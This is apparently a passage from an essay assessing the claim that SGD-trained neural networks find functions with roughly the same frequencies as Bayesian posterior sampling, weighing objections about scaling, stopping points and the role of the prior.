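A commenter on Skalse's post found the results convincing but wondered whether they would scale, since a network might resemble random search less as it undergoes more gradient descent. Skalse replied to similar doubts by pointing to the overtraining experiments, where extra epochs either made little difference to the agreement or improved it.

This answers only part of the question. Gradients become small once a network classifies every training example correctly and confidently, so 64 more epochs may not move the weights far. On a harder task, the weights might have to move much further before the network fits S. Corrupting the labels probably made the task harder in this way, and agreement was much worse there.

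Another doubt concerned where SGD stops. Training usually ends soon after the weights enter the region that fits S, whereas random sampling draws weights from the whole region. One commenter suggested that this matters little, because almost all of a high-dimensional region's volume lies close to its edge. In a ball with 1.85 million dimensions, one for each weight in the digit network, all but about a hundred-millionth of the volume lies in an outer shell whose thickness is 0.001% of the radius. But the regions in weight space are not balls, and SGD could stop near the edge without stopping evenly along it. The commenter knew of no work showing that SGD stops evenly along the edge.

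In the discussion of *Parsing Chris Mingard on Neural Networks*, Mingard argued that we should by default expect the match to hold for larger networks too. Gradient descent with very small steps and uniform noise eventually samples from much the same distribution as the posterior, so Mingard argued that only the uneven noise in SGD could make its bias drastically better at large scale. Mingard knew of no good theoretical reason to think it would.

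Interstice was not persuaded, and suspected it mattered more that ordinary training adds no uniform noise and uses larger steps. This position seems stronger, because the theoretical result depends on both the added noise and a very long run, and the networks in the experiments had neither. A result about a different procedure gives little reason to expect SGD to behave the same way, however large the network. Mingard called the extension to larger networks a conjecture. Before accepting it, he wanted a rigorous comparison between finite networks trained by SGD and the same networks sampled at random.

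### From matching frequencies to the role of SGD

One reviewer of *Why Neural Networks Generalise, and Why They Are (Kind of) Bayesian* models training as drawing random weights, then updating on the fact that the final weights fit the data. The reviewer thinks the experiments show this model to be basically accurate, and concludes that good generalisation must come mostly from the prior. Mingard and colleagues draw much the same conclusion about why overparameterised networks generalise at all, but add that researchers still need to explain how the prior and the data interact.

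The digit experiments support a version of this claim. Replacing SGD with random sampling would barely change the average error, so SGD is not necessary for low error on this task. But SGD could still have a useful bias of its own. It might independently prefer the same functions as the prior, perhaps because both favour functions that change smoothly from one input to the next. In that case the frequencies would also match.

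Separating these possibilities requires changing the prior and checking whether the functions found by training change with it. They did for the seven-bit networks with large initial weights. Mingard's tanh networks on digits followed the prior much less closely, since those trained from large initial weights made far fewer mistakes than posterior samples did. This suggests that the close match on ordinary digit networks depends partly on the strength of their prior. When the prior puts most of its probability on a few accurate functions, training is unlikely to find any others.

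Independent research also supports the weaker claim that SGD is not necessary for generalisation. *Neural Redshift* notes that untrained language models already show a simplicity bias, and that networks still generalise when researchers find their weights without random batches or without gradients. In *Loss Landscapes are all you need* (2023), for example, networks found by gradient-free search generalised about as well as SGD-trained ones, although the researchers acknowledge that they showed no direct link between gradient descent and volume. None of these tests compares how often two methods reach the same function.

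Skalse, writing as logical lunatic, argues more generally that a very flexible learner should not be expected to generalise without some special reason. Gaussian processes and neural networks both generalise, and they correspond fairly closely, so it would be strange if they did so for completely different reasons. The argument is reasonable but weaker than it seems, because random forests are also flexible and can generalise, and few people would conclude that they work for the same reason as neural networks. The argument rests on the close correspondence, so it depends on the control that the study lacks.

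The conclusion about SGD concerns why overparameterised networks generalise at all, not how tuning can improve them. Mingard and colleagues argue that if the optimiser supplied the main bias, most of that bias would already be present in plain gradient descent, which generalises almost as well as SGD. They regard most research on batch size and flat minima as work on tuning. Keskar and colleagues, for instance, found that small batches improved accuracy by up to 5%, and explicitly said that their results were not about overfitting.

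The distinction is clear on the digits, where the posterior accounts for nearly all of the improvement over guessing, but less so when the prior is weak. A researcher who looked only at the tanh network with large initial weights would have good reason to think the optimiser is part of why it generalises at all.
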